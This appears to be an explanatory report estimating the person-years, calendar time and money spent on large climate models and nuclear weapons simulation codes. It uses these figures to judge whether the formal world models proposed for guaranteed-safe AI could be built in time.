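# The Labor and Cost of Building and Maintaining Large Simulation Models, and What They Imply for Formal World Models

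## The question and how labor is counted

An engineered simulation model is a program that people write from explicit equations and rules to reproduce how a real system behaves. Examples include climate models and the programs engineers use to calculate the temperature of a reactor core or the strength of a car body in a crash. Specialist teams have worked on the largest models over several decades. Their work includes writing the program, validation (checking its output against the real system) and upkeep (everything needed to keep a finished model running, correct and current).

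Some proposals for making advanced AI systems safe depend on a formal world model, which is a mathematical description of a domain, with exact semantics, against which people can prove claims about safety. Nobody has yet built one for a domain as large as the climate or the human body, so engineered simulation models and large hand-built knowledge bases are the closest available guide to how much labor and money one would take.

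### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) groups a family of such proposals under one name and one architecture. The architecture has three components that together yield a quantitative guarantee about an AI system. The world model describes how the system's outputs affect the outside world. The safety specification states exactly which outcomes are acceptable, in the world model's terms. The verifier takes the AI system, or one of its outputs, and produces a certificate that the specification holds in the world model. The strongest certificate is a formal proof that a machine can check, while weaker ones put a sound upper limit on the probability of a violation.

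Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI system that proposes DNA sequences for manufacture. The specification requires rejecting any sequence that could be used to make a pathogen or a toxic substance, and the world model relates molecular structure to disease. The verifier must show that the risk of harmful use stays below a fixed bound for each proposed sequence. Without the world model, it could still establish facts about the sequence itself, such as that it is not on any list of known pathogens, but not what the molecule would do in a body. They describe this as the difference between verifying how inputs relate to outputs and verifying how inputs relate to outcomes.

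Any such certificate holds only relative to the world model, so errors in the model weaken the guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proven safe in the model over n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With an error rate of one in a thousand over a thousand steps, that lower bound is about 37%. Raising it to 99% over the same number of steps requires an error rate of about one in 100,000.

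This is the main reason people need to be able to inspect the model. Its designers' assumptions may hold only part of the time, so the designers have to specify where each part of the model applies and how uncertain it is. They have to do this in a form that experts can audit or that monitors can check while the system runs. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of obtaining a world model in levels, by how much safety each would give if it succeeded. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1. Level 3 requires that human experts fully audit the causal models, and level 4 requires formal verification that the model is a sound abstraction of physical law.

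In machine learning, "world model" usually refers to a network that has learned to predict the consequences of actions. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) argues that predictive accuracy alone does not show that such a model is safe. Errors in its observations, memory or dynamics can lead to unsafe decisions and persist when the model updates. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent refine a predictive model from experience and build a symbolic abstraction alongside it for verification.

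A formal world model need not be exact, however. For many safety claims, a sound over-approximation is enough. Such a model allows every behavior the real system can show, and possibly more, so a proof of safety in the model also holds for the real system. For example, if a car braking on a particular road always stops within 38 to 45 meters, a model that allows any stopping distance from 30 to 60 meters is sound. If the car never hits an obstacle in that model, it never hits one on the road. A model that allows only 40 to 44 meters is closer to the truth on average, but it is useless for the proof because the real car may need 45 meters to stop. Formally, if any real state evolves and we translate the result into the model's terms, that result must lie within what we get by translating the original state first and then letting the model evolve.

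The device matters for labor because it lets builders leave things out. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it for human behavior. The model would define a set of things a person might do, without predicting which of them will happen, and the verifier would have to check the specification against every one. But if the model allows too much, some disaster becomes possible under every policy, and the verifier cannot prove any policy safe.

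Engineers already write adequate models by hand where the environment is known or controllable, as it is for some aircraft controllers. Dalrymple and colleagues expect this approach to give the best understanding of a model's assumptions. They concede that it may fail for systems as complex as the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem, and for those they suggest machine learning, including language models that write the world model as readable code. Still, the applications they suggest include stabilizing the climate, with a world model of climate dynamics under various interventions, and medical diagnosis, with a model of the human body. Existing simulation models are therefore a direct comparison in the climate case, because the world model would have to represent much of what climate models represent now.

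The labor objection to this program is that comparable models took decades to build and required hundreds to thousands of person-years of work. Powerful AI may arrive within years, so a world model that took as long would come too late to make that AI safe. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) raises a broader objection to hand-built knowledge. He reads 70 years of AI research as evidence that general methods that exploit computation are ultimately far more effective than methods that rely on what people already know.

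### What the figures count

The labor objection combines two quantities, effort and calendar time. Effort is measured in person-years, where one person-year is one person's full-time work for a year. Calendar time is the time from a project's start to a usable result, however many people work on it. Ten people working for two years and two people working for ten both put in 20 person-years, but the first group finishes eight years sooner. Published figures for large models may give person-years, calendar time, lines of code, assertions or money, and there is no reliable way to convert between them.

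The total number of person-years, apparently the most direct measure of labor, depends on which work is counted. People who build scientific models usually do more than write code. A researcher who devises a new parameterization (a simplified formula that stands in for a process too small or too complex to simulate directly, such as the formation of cloud droplets) may spend two years on measurements and papers and one month on code. A total based on payroll records includes all of that time, while an estimate based on the finished code includes only about a month. The right figure depends on how it will be used. A team building a second model of the same domain can read the papers and skip most of the two years. The payroll figure is a better guide for a team entering a domain nobody has modeled, because that team will have to do the research as well.

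Even in commercial software, which labor gets counted is a matter of convention. The *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (USC Center for Software Engineering, 2000) is the reference text for a long-established method of estimating software costs. It includes project managers and program librarians in its person-months but excludes computer operators, secretaries and higher management, and it defines a person-month as 152 working hours. The amount of work done in a person-month also varies with the staff. In COCOMO II, a project whose analysts and programmers both rank at the 15th percentile needs about 3.5 times the effort of one where both rank at the 90th.

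Anyone with access to a program can count its lines of source code, but the count measures only size, and only roughly. The conversion ratios that the USC Center for Software Engineering used put the same unit of functionality at 107 lines in Fortran 77 and 71 in Fortran 95, so a model in the older dialect looks about 50% larger for the same content. Lines also differ in difficulty. COCOMO II multiplies effort by 0.73 for very simple code and by 1.74 for the hardest kind, so its effort estimates for two programs of equal length can differ by more than a factor of two. Lines produced by a tool also take much less labor than lines written by hand. The default rate for automatic translation from one system to another is 2,400 statements per person-month, about fourteen times the rate COCOMO II gives for an average hand-written program of a million lines.

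A line count of a finished program leaves out work that left no lines in it, such as writing code that was later discarded. If a project delivers 100,000 lines after discarding 20,000, COCOMO II estimates the effort as if it had delivered 120,000. The discarded share may be much larger in research, where a group may try several schemes for the same process and keep only one.

Shared code causes a different error. Modeling groups borrow components from each other, so two climate models may contain the same ocean component, and each group can truthfully report its full line count. But adding the two totals counts the ocean component twice, and converting either total into person-years credits that group with labor that another group performed. Counting borrowed code as free would be equally wrong. The USC Center for Software Engineering draws on an analysis of nearly 3,000 reused modules at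 NASA, which found that merely assessing, selecting and assimilating a component cost about 5% of what writing it would have cost. Small modifications were disproportionately expensive, because a programmer has to understand the code before changing it and then check how it connects to everything else. Adapting an unfamiliar module can cost more than writing a new one.

The usual unit for knowledge bases is the assertion, which is one fact or rule that someone has entered. Assertions have the same faults as lines of code, perhaps to a greater degree. "Every dog is a mammal" and a rule that sets the conditions under which a contract lapses each count as one assertion, but the first takes seconds to write and the second may take an expert several days. A good general rule can also replace a thousand specific facts, so improving the knowledge base can lower the count.

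The USC Center for Software Engineering avoids dollar estimates because organizations differ so much in what they include under labor (overheads, pensions, office rent, profit) and because inflation and exchange rates also change the figures. Simulation adds the cost of the computers. In *Productivity and Software Development Effort Estimation in HPC*, a doctoral study of high-performance computing, Wienke includes hardware, infrastructure, energy, software licenses, maintenance and programmers' work on the codes in the cost of a university computing center. She remarks that those in charge had previously taken the programmers' effort for granted. A budget for "the model" may contain any mixture of these costs.

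The labor objection depends on calendar time, which is the easiest quantity to misread. Many large models have no completion date. Their builders had a usable version early on and extended it for as long as funding lasted, so a model's age is not the time it took to build. Gaps in funding also add years without adding work. Saying that a model "took decades" may therefore mean that no one could have had it sooner, or only that people have been improving it for decades, and the objection is far stronger on the first reading.

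### Effort and calendar time in a worked example

COCOMO II relates three of these measures, namely lines of code, effort and calendar time. The USC Center for Software Engineering fitted its constants to data from 161 completed projects. The equation for effort is

PM = 2.94 × Size^E × (product of the effort multipliers)

where PM is effort in person-months and Size is the program's length in thousands of lines. There are seventeen effort multipliers, for such things as the required reliability, the complexity of the product and the ability of the staff, and each equals 1 for an average project. The exponent is

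E = 0.91 + 0.01 × (sum of five scale factors)

The scale factors cover the novelty of the product, the rigidity of its requirements, how far the team has resolved the risks in its design, how well the parties work together, and how mature the organization's procedures are. At the middle ("nominal") ratings they sum to 18.97, which makes E almost exactly 1.10. A second equation gives the schedule, in months:

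TDEV = 3.67 × PM^F, with F = 0.28 + 0.2 × (E − 0.91)

A program of one million lines is near the size of the larger climate models. With every rating nominal, the effort is 2.94 × 1000^1.10, or about 5,850 person-months, which is roughly 490 person-years. The exponent F is then 0.318, which gives a schedule of about 58 months, or a little under five years. Dividing effort by schedule gives an average staff of 101.

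The result moves a good deal with the settings, as a few variations on the same million lines show.

| Settings | Person-years | Calendar time | Average staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ratings nominal | 490 | 4.8 years | 101 |
| Exponent E of 1.15 | 690 | 5.9 years | 117 |
| Very high complexity | 650 | 5.3 years | 123 |
| Extra high complexity | 850 | 5.8 years | 148 |
| Nominal ratings, schedule cut by a quarter | 700 | 3.6 years | 193 |
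| Best rating on all five scale factors | 130 | 2.4 years | 55 |
| Worst rating on all five scale factors | 1,170 | 8.1 years | 144 |

The second row uses an exponent of 1.15 because the USC Center for Software Engineering does so in an example of an "average, large project", although its nominal ratings give 1.10. For a million lines of code, the higher exponent adds 200 person-years to the estimate. The two complexity rows are the most relevant to simulation because "very high" is the rating for code that solves partial differential equations with simple parallelization, and "extra high" covers complex parallelization and the accurate analysis of noisy data.

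Because E exceeds 1 in the equations, large programs take more effort per line than small ones, which matters for the labor objection. Under nominal ratings, a million-line program takes about 26% more effort than ten separate programs of 100,000 lines each. The USC Center for Software Engineering attributes this to the growing burden of communication between people and of fitting the parts together. It also gives a formula for the work of fitting parts together. If a system has ten modules that all connect with one another, changing two of them means rechecking 17 of the 45 connections.

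The other feature is that calendar time grows much more slowly than effort, roughly as its cube root. Doubling the effort lengthens the schedule by only a quarter, but a tenfold reduction in effort (with the scale factors unchanged) shortens it by only about half.

Adding staff can shorten the schedule, but not by much. In the schedule-compression row, finishing 14 months sooner nearly doubles the average staff and raises the cost by 43%. COCOMO II has no rating for compressing a schedule by more than a quarter. The method therefore doesn't support the calculation that 490 people would complete the program in one year.

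The best-known statement of this limit is Brooks's law, that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, published it in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). The people already doing the work have to teach the newcomers, some tasks cannot be divided, and the number of pairs who may have to coordinate grows roughly as the square of the headcount, from 190 pairs among 20 people to 4,950 among 100. Brooks presented the law as a deliberate oversimplification, and it concerns people who join late. A project can still start with a large team if someone can first divide the work into nearly independent parts. Much of the dispute over whether anyone could build a formal world model in time is about how far the work could be divided this way.

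The equations also give a rough breakdown of the effort by activity. In the default breakdown, writing code accounts for about 29% of development, or some 140 of the 490 person-years. Requirements and design take about 31%, testing and other assessment about 21%, and management, tools and deployment the rest. The USC Center for Software Engineering offers these percentages as draft starting points that each project should adjust. If they are roughly right, a tool that did all the coding would still leave more than two thirds of the development effort.

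### How far the formula fits scientific models

A formula becomes less reliable the more a project differs from those the formula was based on. The USC Center for Software Engineering recommends that every organization recalibrate at least the leading constants using its own past projects, and reports that this makes the method significantly more accurate. To do this, builders of scientific models would first need reliable effort records, which are scarce for the reasons already given.

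There is some direct evidence on simulation codes, but it covers a narrow kind of work. *Applicability of the software cost model COCOMO II to HPC projects* (Miller, Wienke and colleagues, 2018) compared COCOMO II's estimates with the effort that programmers reported when they adapted existing codes to run in parallel on graphics processors. Wienke summarizes this line of work as finding that COCOMO II is "not directly applicable" to high-performance computing. One difficulty is that gaining the last few percentage points of speed takes a great deal of labor but may add hardly any lines of code. Wienke's alternative therefore relates effort to the performance that the programmers achieve instead of to lines of code. This is good evidence that COCOMO II does not account for the labor of tuning, but it does not test COCOMO II on a new model written from scratch, so whether the method works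 in that case remains an open question.

The way scientific models are developed is another reason for caution. *Cost Models for Future Software Life Cycle Processes*, which introduced the revised method, acknowledges that the original COCOMO had increasing difficulty with software that developers build by successive evolution. The revision was meant to address this, but its schedule equation still needs a definite start and finish. In a conventional project, the schedule runs from when the requirements are settled to when the customer accepts the product. By default, the USC Center for Software Engineering adds 18% to effort and 25% to calendar time for the phases before and after its main estimate, which would bring the nominal million-line program to about 575 person-years and six years. Those allowances suit a customer who knows roughly what the software should do. They would not cover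 the work of finding out which equations describe a system, which is often most of the work of building a scientific model.

It seems reasonable to trust COCOMO II for the order of magnitude of the programming effort in a large model and for the general relation between effort and calendar time, but not for much else. The scale factors, which a user has to rate by judgment, can by themselves move the estimate for a million lines of code from 130 to 1,170 person-years. A formal world model also involves machine-checked proof, which the reliability scale does not cover. The highest rating on that scale, for software whose failure would risk human life, adds 26% to the effort.

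## Climate models

Climate models calculate how the atmosphere, ocean, land and ice change over years or centuries. They are the closest comparison for a formal world model of the climate. Several groups have rebuilt a climate model since about 2002, and their experience gives some idea of how much work a second model takes once much of the science exists. For the labor objection, that matters more than how much work the original took.

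### What the code contains

A climate model is several models joined together. *The software architecture of climate models* (Alexander and Easterbrook, 2015) analyzed the source code of eight climate models, six of them full-scale global models and two simpler ones that run faster. The main components are an atmosphere, an ocean, land, sea ice and a coupler, a program that transfers mass and energy between the others. Some models also include atmospheric chemistry, vegetation, or ocean chemistry and biology. The atmosphere is the largest component in all six full-scale models.

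An atmosphere model divides the air into grid cells. Its dynamical core solves equations of fluid motion for the winds and pressures that the grid can resolve, and parameterizations represent smaller processes, such as clouds and turbulence. The parameterizations take up far more code. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023) reports that the atmosphere part of a US government weather model has 42,387 lines in its dynamical core and 334,191 in the physics package that holds the parameterizations. The physics package is almost eight times as long, although it may include alternative schemes that no single forecast uses.

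A finer grid will not make the parameterizations unnecessary any time soon. In Quanta Magazine's *Climate Physicists Face the Ghosts in Their Machines* (2026), Tapio Schneider, a climate scientist at Caltech, estimates that simulating low clouds directly would take about 100 billion times the available computing power. George Matheou, who studies clouds at the University of Connecticut, says that an error of 2 or 3% in cloud cover changes the projected warming by several degrees Celsius. Modelers therefore add terms that imitate the effect of clouds and adjust them until the model reproduces past observations. Nobody can derive these terms from physical law alone, so anyone trying to prove something about the climate would first have to bound the error in each one. Based on the line count above, such terms could make up most of the model.

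How the components connect affects how easily separate teams can work on them. In the models from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) and NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, each component connects only to the coupler. This lets a group swap in a different ocean component with little effort, as the Goddard Institute often does, but the coupler must handle exchanges among four or five components. The three European models that Alexander and Easterbrook analyzed connect only the atmosphere and the ocean to the coupler, with land inside the atmosphere component and sea ice inside the ocean component. This simplifies the coupling but reduces flexibility somewhat.

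Few groups write every component themselves. The University of Victoria in Canada adapted its ocean model from an American laboratory's and took much of its land code from the UK's Hadley Centre. Even NCAR, a far larger institution, uses ocean and sea-ice models from Los Alamos National Laboratory. Several European models share an ocean model called NEMO, which a consortium of five institutions now manages. Alexander wrote on the blog ClimateSight that sharing gives the field two or three very good ocean models instead of a dozen mediocre ones. But agreement between two models is weaker evidence when they share code.

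A group can assemble a coupled model from existing parts without writing any of the major components itself. *DIY the Integrated Climate Model and its computational performance* (2014) describes one that combines a German atmosphere model, the NEMO ocean model and a French coupler within the framework of an earlier model. However, borrowing code can make later maintenance harder. The Met Office, the UK's national weather service, once adopted an American ocean model and altered it to fit its own system. Easterbrook (2012) explains in *Code Design and Quality Control* that these changes prevented the Met Office from incorporating improvements later made to the original, so its copy eventually fell behind.

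### Who writes the code and how it grows

Scientists have written most of the code in climate models themselves. Easterbrook's explanation is that the work requires knowledge of physical processes, so a scientist can usually write the code more easily than explain to a programmer what it should do. Scientists also can't easily predict what a model will need, so deciding what to add is part of the research. As the models grew, groups hired specialists to maintain the shared infrastructure, but most of these specialists also had advanced training in the earth sciences, typically a doctorate. A new project would have to recruit from the same small pool.

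The work is also harder to divide than a diagram of the components suggests. According to Easterbrook, a change in one module often requires changes throughout the model, and groups often have to rewrite code from outside contributors before accepting it. Alexander and Easterbrook add that each laboratory has much unwritten knowledge about its own model, so Brooks's law is likely to apply.

By about 2012, the Met Office's Unified Model and NCAR's Community Earth System Model (CESM) each had close to a million lines of code. According to Piwonski's *Insight Earth System Models*, the Earth system model of the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg has about 900,000 lines, developed over decades. The Met Office's model grew from 100,000 lines in 1993 to nearly a million in 2008, or by about 60,000 lines a year. Alexander and Easterbrook attribute most of this growth to new physical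 processes and more sophisticated versions of existing ones.

The Met Office already had a model in 1993, with a tenth as much code as the later version. With nominal ratings, the COCOMO II estimate for a program of 100,000 lines is about 39 person-years. Most of the later work therefore went into extending a model that people could already use. Whether a small first version would be good enough for a safety proof depends on the claim being proved. For instance, a model without the carbon cycle cannot support a proof about carbon uptake.

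Even full-scale models vary widely in size. Alexander and Easterbrook removed the code for unused options before counting, because their earlier counts of whole packages had tended to reflect how many options each package offered. On this stricter count, the largest of the six full-scale models had seven times as many lines as the smallest, and 20 times as many as the smaller of the two simple models. Climate models therefore provide no standard size for predicting the cost of a formal world model of the climate.

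### What a climate model costs

In the blog post *What's the pricetag on a Global Climate Model?*, Easterbrook (2010) roughly estimated the total cost. He warned that an exact figure is almost impossible to calculate because building the model overlaps so much with research, so he began with a deliberate overestimate that counts everyone at a modeling laboratory.

A typical laboratory had about 200 people, including technicians and administrators, and most of the models he had looked at were at least 20 years old. Two hundred people working for 20 years is 4,000 person-years, which comes to $600 million at an average salary of $150,000 a year, including benefits and overheads.

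Easterbrook based his estimate of computing costs on the German climate computing center in Hamburg, which had an annual budget of around 30 million euros. Treating euros as dollars, he added another $600 million for 20 years of that budget. The center's latest supercomputer had cost 35 million euros, so he added roughly $200 million for a new one every five years and storage for the data. This brought the total to $1.4 billion.

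Easterbrook then asked modelers at the Institut Pierre Simon Laplace (IPSL), a climate research institute in Paris, about the estimate over lunch. They thought 50 people a year for 20 years, or 1,000 person-years, was closer to the effort that had gone into the model itself. On that view, the other three quarters of the research at such a laboratory uses the model but is not essential for developing it. He assumed that development also takes about a quarter of the computing, which lowered the total to $350 million.

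| | Whole laboratory | Model development only |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 200 | 50 |
| Person-years over 20 years | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Salaries | $600 million | $150 million |
| Running the computing center | $600 million | $150 million |
| Supercomputers and storage | $200 million | $50 million |
| Total | $1.4 billion | $350 million |

Easterbrook based these informal estimates on round numbers and a lunchtime conversation, not on payroll or time records. The lower estimate is at least plausible, since it is not far above the 850 person-years that COCOMO II predicts for a million lines of the most complex code. The 4,000 figure should not serve as the labor cost of a climate model, because it includes all the science that people did with the finished model. In both columns, computing costs more than labor.

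Easterbrook mentions that the Canadian climate center built its model with a team a tenth the size, although the team shared a lot of code with the national weather service and the model had fewer features. He still put the likely cost above $100 million, because a smaller team needs nearly as much computing.

All these figures describe the accumulated labor and cost of an existing model. Easterbrook also estimated that five scientists and five scientific programmers could rewrite an existing model from scratch, using what scientists already know, in around five years, including testing and validation. He called this a complete guess. It amounts to 50 person-years, a twentieth of the IPSL figure, and about $7.5 million in salaries at his rate.

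Easterbrook concluded that nobody could replace a state-of-the-art climate model for much less than its original development cost. Climate science moves fast, so a replacement that took five years to build would be five years out of date when it was finished. Adding the latest science during construction would require a large research effort, which would bring the cost back up to that of the original model.

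The conclusion holds only for someone who needs a state-of-the-art model. A safety proof could use an older one if the limits on its errors were wide enough. But the guess of 50 person-years looks too low. It is less than half the most favorable COCOMO II estimate for a million lines, and not much more than the 35 person-years implied by the default rate for automatic translation. Easterbrook also knew of no one who had tried it.

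### Rebuilding with inherited parts

Easterbrook's nearest example was ICON, a new model from the Max Planck Institute with a different kind of grid. In 2010 the project was eight years old and had grown from a couple of people to about a dozen. If the team grew steadily, it had already put in about 56 person-years, more than his guess for a complete model. The model was still far from finished, even though it reused much of the physics code from ECHAM, the institute's older atmosphere model. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the new grid required a new approach to the dynamics and much of the early work was pure research.

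ICON has since become a much larger project. *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution* (2025) credits its continued development to a partnership that includes the German and Swiss weather services, the Max Planck Institute, the German climate computing center and two technical universities. The paper's project ran ICON on a grid of about one kilometer, supported by German government grants and time on some of Europe's largest supercomputers. The partners are still developing ICON after more than 20 years, so its total labor can't be estimated from the figure of a dozen people.

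The Met Office is replacing the Unified Model partly because its latitude-longitude grid crowds points together near the poles, and partly because new supercomputers mix several types of processor. The replacement, LFRic, is named after Lewis Fry Richardson, a pioneer of numerical weather prediction. It has a new dynamical core with more evenly spaced points and a new software infrastructure, but much of the rest is inherited. *The Next Generation Modelling Systems Programme* describes the Met Office's plan to move the Unified Model's parameterizations and chemistry into the new framework, keep the NEMO ocean model, and join the components with an existing coupler.

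The LFRic developers separated the model's scientific code from the instructions for running it on many processors, and built a tool, PSyclone, to generate those instructions. The model ran in serial for many months while they wrote the first version of PSyclone, but within two weeks of the full tool becoming available, they could run the model on 220,000 processor cores (*LFRic*, 2018).

The overall schedule has slipped. The 2018 plan was to have a full weather model around 2020 and run it against the Unified Model for three or four years before switching, which implied a replacement in 2023 or 2024. *Simulations of idealised 3D atmospheric flows on terrestrial planets using LFRic-Atmosphere* (2023) gave the mid-2020s as the aim for operational forecasts. The Met Office now plans for 2027/28. The forecasting systems it introduced in January 2026 are still versions of the Unified Model, according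 to the Met Office's *Numerical weather prediction models*. The first next-generation component to enter service was a program for processing observations, according to the Met Office's *Parallel Suite 47 (PS47) overview*.

Writing the atmospheric science code accounts for little of the remaining time. The project that developed it delivered its final milestones in spring 2023, and the project that coupled the atmosphere to the ocean, ice, land and rivers delivered its own that summer. More than four years will pass between finishing that code and using it for forecasts. A more recent account from the Met Office includes a four-year period for evaluating the model. The programme also has to build new systems for observations and verification, make LFRic run fast enough, and work around the arrival of a new supercomputer, so not all of the delay is labor. The Met Office lists at least 17 projects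 in the programme but gives no headcount or budget, so the programme can't be compared directly with Easterbrook's 50 person-years.

E3SM, the US Department of Energy's model, started with the most existing code. Undark's *Earth Models Can Predict the Planet’s Future, But Not Their Own* (2025) traces it to an early version of CESM, a complete working model that the department had helped NCAR build. The department launched E3SM as a separate project in 2014 to use its own supercomputers and study questions about energy. The project reached its main goal in 2023, with a simulation for a computer that performs a quintillion calculations a second. It froze version 3.0 in March 2024, and Undark reported that a fourth phase would begin in 2026.

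Undark found about $100 million in announced funding for E3SM between 2018 and 2022, a figure that excludes its initial development. At Easterbrook's $150,000 per person-year, that sum would pay for about 670 person-years, or fewer at more recent salaries. E3SM was therefore a large project even though it started from a complete model. Most of the effort presumably went into a finer grid, new hardware and better science, which a plain copy would not need.

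E3SM's *Decadal Vision (2026–2035)* (2026) attributes the historically slow improvement of climate models to persistent errors in representing processes smaller than a grid cell. By this account, unsolved research problems have slowed progress at least as much as programming has. The project is now turning toward predictions three months to ten years ahead and plans to combine physical equations with AI. In *From the PI, February ’26* (2026), the project's leader describes its continuing reorganization around the Department of Energy's new priorities.

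Politics can also affect how long development takes. The proposed federal budget for 2026 would have cut the department's spending on Earth and environmental modeling from around $110 million to $30 million. The 2027 budget request would end funding for climate change research but keep some for AI-enabled modeling of the Earth and energy systems.

### Starting from scratch

The Climate Modeling Alliance (CliMA), led by Schneider at Caltech, is the clearest attempt to write a climate model from scratch. When the project began in 2018, its members hoped to have the model running within five years, which MIT News' *New climate model to be built from the ground up* called an aggressive timeline. Caltech took the clouds and the learning algorithms, MIT the ocean, and the Naval Postgraduate School the computational core of the atmosphere, while NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory helped model particular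 processes. The atmosphere and ocean were to use the same numerical algorithms, which is much easier to arrange in a new model than in one that combines components from different laboratories.

The CliMA model took about two years longer than its team had hoped. Quanta Magazine reported in February 2026 that it was running and that the team would present it at a conference in Japan the following month. *The Climate Modeling Alliance Atmosphere Dynamical Core* (Yatunin, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) describes the equations and performance of one central part of the model. Schneider says the model is already more accurate than others on key measures, but he based this on preliminary tests of his own group's work. In August 2026 CliMA still described itself as building a new Earth system model, so the report that the model was running does not mean it was finished.

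The project's planned budget and staff size give a rough idea of the effort. The Christian Science Monitor article *Tapio Schneider* describes the original plan as a five-year, $25 million effort, which would pay for about 170 person-years at Easterbrook's rate. Slides by Schneider on the Krell Institute's website give the alliance's size as about 60 scientists, applied mathematicians and engineers. If all 60 had worked full time for seven years, the total would be 420 person-years, but some of them probably had teaching and other research to do. A total between 170 and 420 seems a fair guess. That is three to eight times Easterbrook's figure for a re-implementation, and less than half of the 1,000 person-years that the IPSL modelers suggested for an established model.

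Even this range leaves out some of the labor. CliMA wanted to set its cloud parameters with machine learning, but researchers had produced only a few dozen high-quality cloud simulations that could serve as training data. A group at Google wrote a new simulation program and used it to produce more than 8,000 simulations, covering 500 locations in the Pacific in all four seasons. CliMA then trained an algorithm on the results. A project in a less active field might have had to produce the simulations itself.

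CliMA's experience weakens the claim that a new climate model must take thousands of person-years. However, the group still needed seven calendar years to get a model running, even with ample funding, a fresh design and decades of published science. A team with a more modest goal might have finished sooner, since CliMA was trying to halve the uncertainty of existing models.

None of these projects made the plain copy that Easterbrook had in mind. In *CLM-JAX v3.2.46*, Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026) made such a copy of a single component, the land model in CESM. They rewrote one configuration of the model in Python so that it could run on graphics processors and calculate how its results depend on its inputs. The paper has six authors, which suggests a small team but is a poor measure of effort. An ocean or atmosphere model may also be much harder to copy.

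Tiny rounding differences can grow during a simulation, so two correct programs may not agree to the last digit. To check their copy, Yuan and colleagues changed the original model's starting state by around 10⁻¹⁴ and measured how far its runs drifted apart. They used that spread as the standard for 32 variables over five simulated years, and found their version numerically indistinguishable from the original. Such a test can show that a copy reproduces the original faithfully, including any scientific errors. The builders of a world model for a new domain would have no original to compare against, so they would have to test their program against the real system.

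## Engineering, nuclear and biological simulation codes

Climate models seem expensive but not exceptional compared with simulation codes in other fields. Nuclear weapons codes took roughly 100 to 250 person-years each. That is well below the 1,000 person-years that modelers in Paris suggested for an established climate model, but close to the range for CliMA, the newest one. Weapons codes and climate models differ less in calendar time. The weapons codes took about eight years to become useful, even though their builders knew the science well and had plenty of money.

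### Nuclear weapons codes

In 1996 the US Department of Energy launched the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI, now called ASC) to certify its nuclear weapons without test explosions. The program paid for new supercomputers and simulation codes at the Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia national laboratories. It had spent about $6 billion by early 2004 (Post 2004, *Lessons Learned from ASCI*). That total includes the machines and their operating software, so it can't be used to estimate the cost of a single code.

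ASCI is unusually good evidence because six of its projects had almost identical requirements. Richard Kendall and Douglass Post, a physicist at Los Alamos, studied these projects using records that covered six years. Post and Votta (2005), in *Computational Science Demands a New Paradigm*, conclude from this study that a staff of 15 to 30 needs about eight years, or 120 to 240 person-years, to develop a three-dimensional weapons simulation for massively parallel computers. Post's earlier slides give a team of at least 10 to 20 for a code with the minimum capability, or 80 to 160 person-years. The laboratories had been modeling nuclear weapons for 50 to 60 years, so the teams spent little of this time finding out what the code should do.

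Post also lists individual projects as they stood around their first milestone. The fifth column below is team size multiplied by age, a rough figure in person-years that assumes the team never changed size.

| Project | Lines of code | Team | Age (years) | Team × age | Met the milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI A | 184,000 | 20 | 3 | 60 | No |
| ASCI B | 490,000 | 22 | 9 | 198 | Yes |
| Antero | 300,000 | 17 | 4 | 68 | No |
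| Shavano | 500,000 | 8 | 3.5 | 28 | No |
| Blanca | 200,000 | 35 | 8 | 280 | No |
| Crestone | 314,000 | 12 | 8 | 96 | Yes |

The two successful projects were eight and nine years old. In summary, Post counts three failures among five projects and says that the failures were the ones with less than eight years of experience. That count appears to leave out Blanca, which had the largest team and the most accumulated effort but missed the milestone. Eight years may therefore have been necessary but did not guarantee success. Shavano had half a million lines of code after only 28 person-years, which suggests that the team inherited much of it.

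The eight-year figure comes partly from a formula. Post converted each program's length into function points, a measure of how many inputs, outputs, files and interfaces a program handles, and raised that number to the power 0.47 to get a schedule in months. He then multiplied the schedule by 1.6 to allow for difficulties in the laboratories' work, including unstable computers and research on algorithms, and added as much as 18 months for recruiting, security clearance and training. For a code with 4,800 function points, the schedule is 4.5 years before these adjustments, 7.2 years after the multiplication, and 8.7 years with the full 18 months added. The factor of 1.6 is a judgment, so the formula adds little to the evidence from the projects.

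With nominal ratings, COCOMO II, the cost formula for commercial software, predicts about 136 person-years for a program as long as Crestone and 223 for one as long as ASCI B, not far from the 96 and 198 in the table. But it predicts schedules of only 3.2 and 3.8 years, less than half the time the projects took. According to Post, ASCI's managers had allowed 3.5 years, which would have been about right for a commercial program of that length.

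The laboratories used much smaller teams, and kept them working longer, than COCOMO II would suggest. Post thinks the number of people who can coordinate their work limits the size of a team, while the pace of development depends on how fast people can think through problems. Six projects are too few to show whether a larger team could have finished sooner, although Blanca's record gives some reason to doubt it. The result still matters for the labor objection, because an estimate that is roughly right about effort can be wrong by a factor of two about calendar time.

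Post and Votta describe six projects, which they give bird names to hide their identities. Egret and Jabiru had a head start of about five years and met every milestone. Hawk and Kite started in mid-1996, missed their first milestones, received more realistic goals and were beginning to succeed eight years later. The laboratories stopped work on the other two, Finch and Gull. Finch had tried to integrate three existing codes, and its planners had underestimated the difficulty of linking processes at different scales. Gull had turned into an overly ambitious computing research project.

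Post attributes the missed milestones to poor planning by senior managers, who fixed both the schedule and the requirements, changed the requirements six months before the deadline and then blamed the teams. He was an insider and not a neutral judge, but the later success of Hawk and Kite supports his account. He also reports that Los Alamos put over half of its code-development resources into a project that involved a large amount of computer science research and failed at a cost of about $100 million. Post and Votta expected most other large projects to do worse than ASCI, because few institutions had as much experience or money.

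### Codes for particle transport

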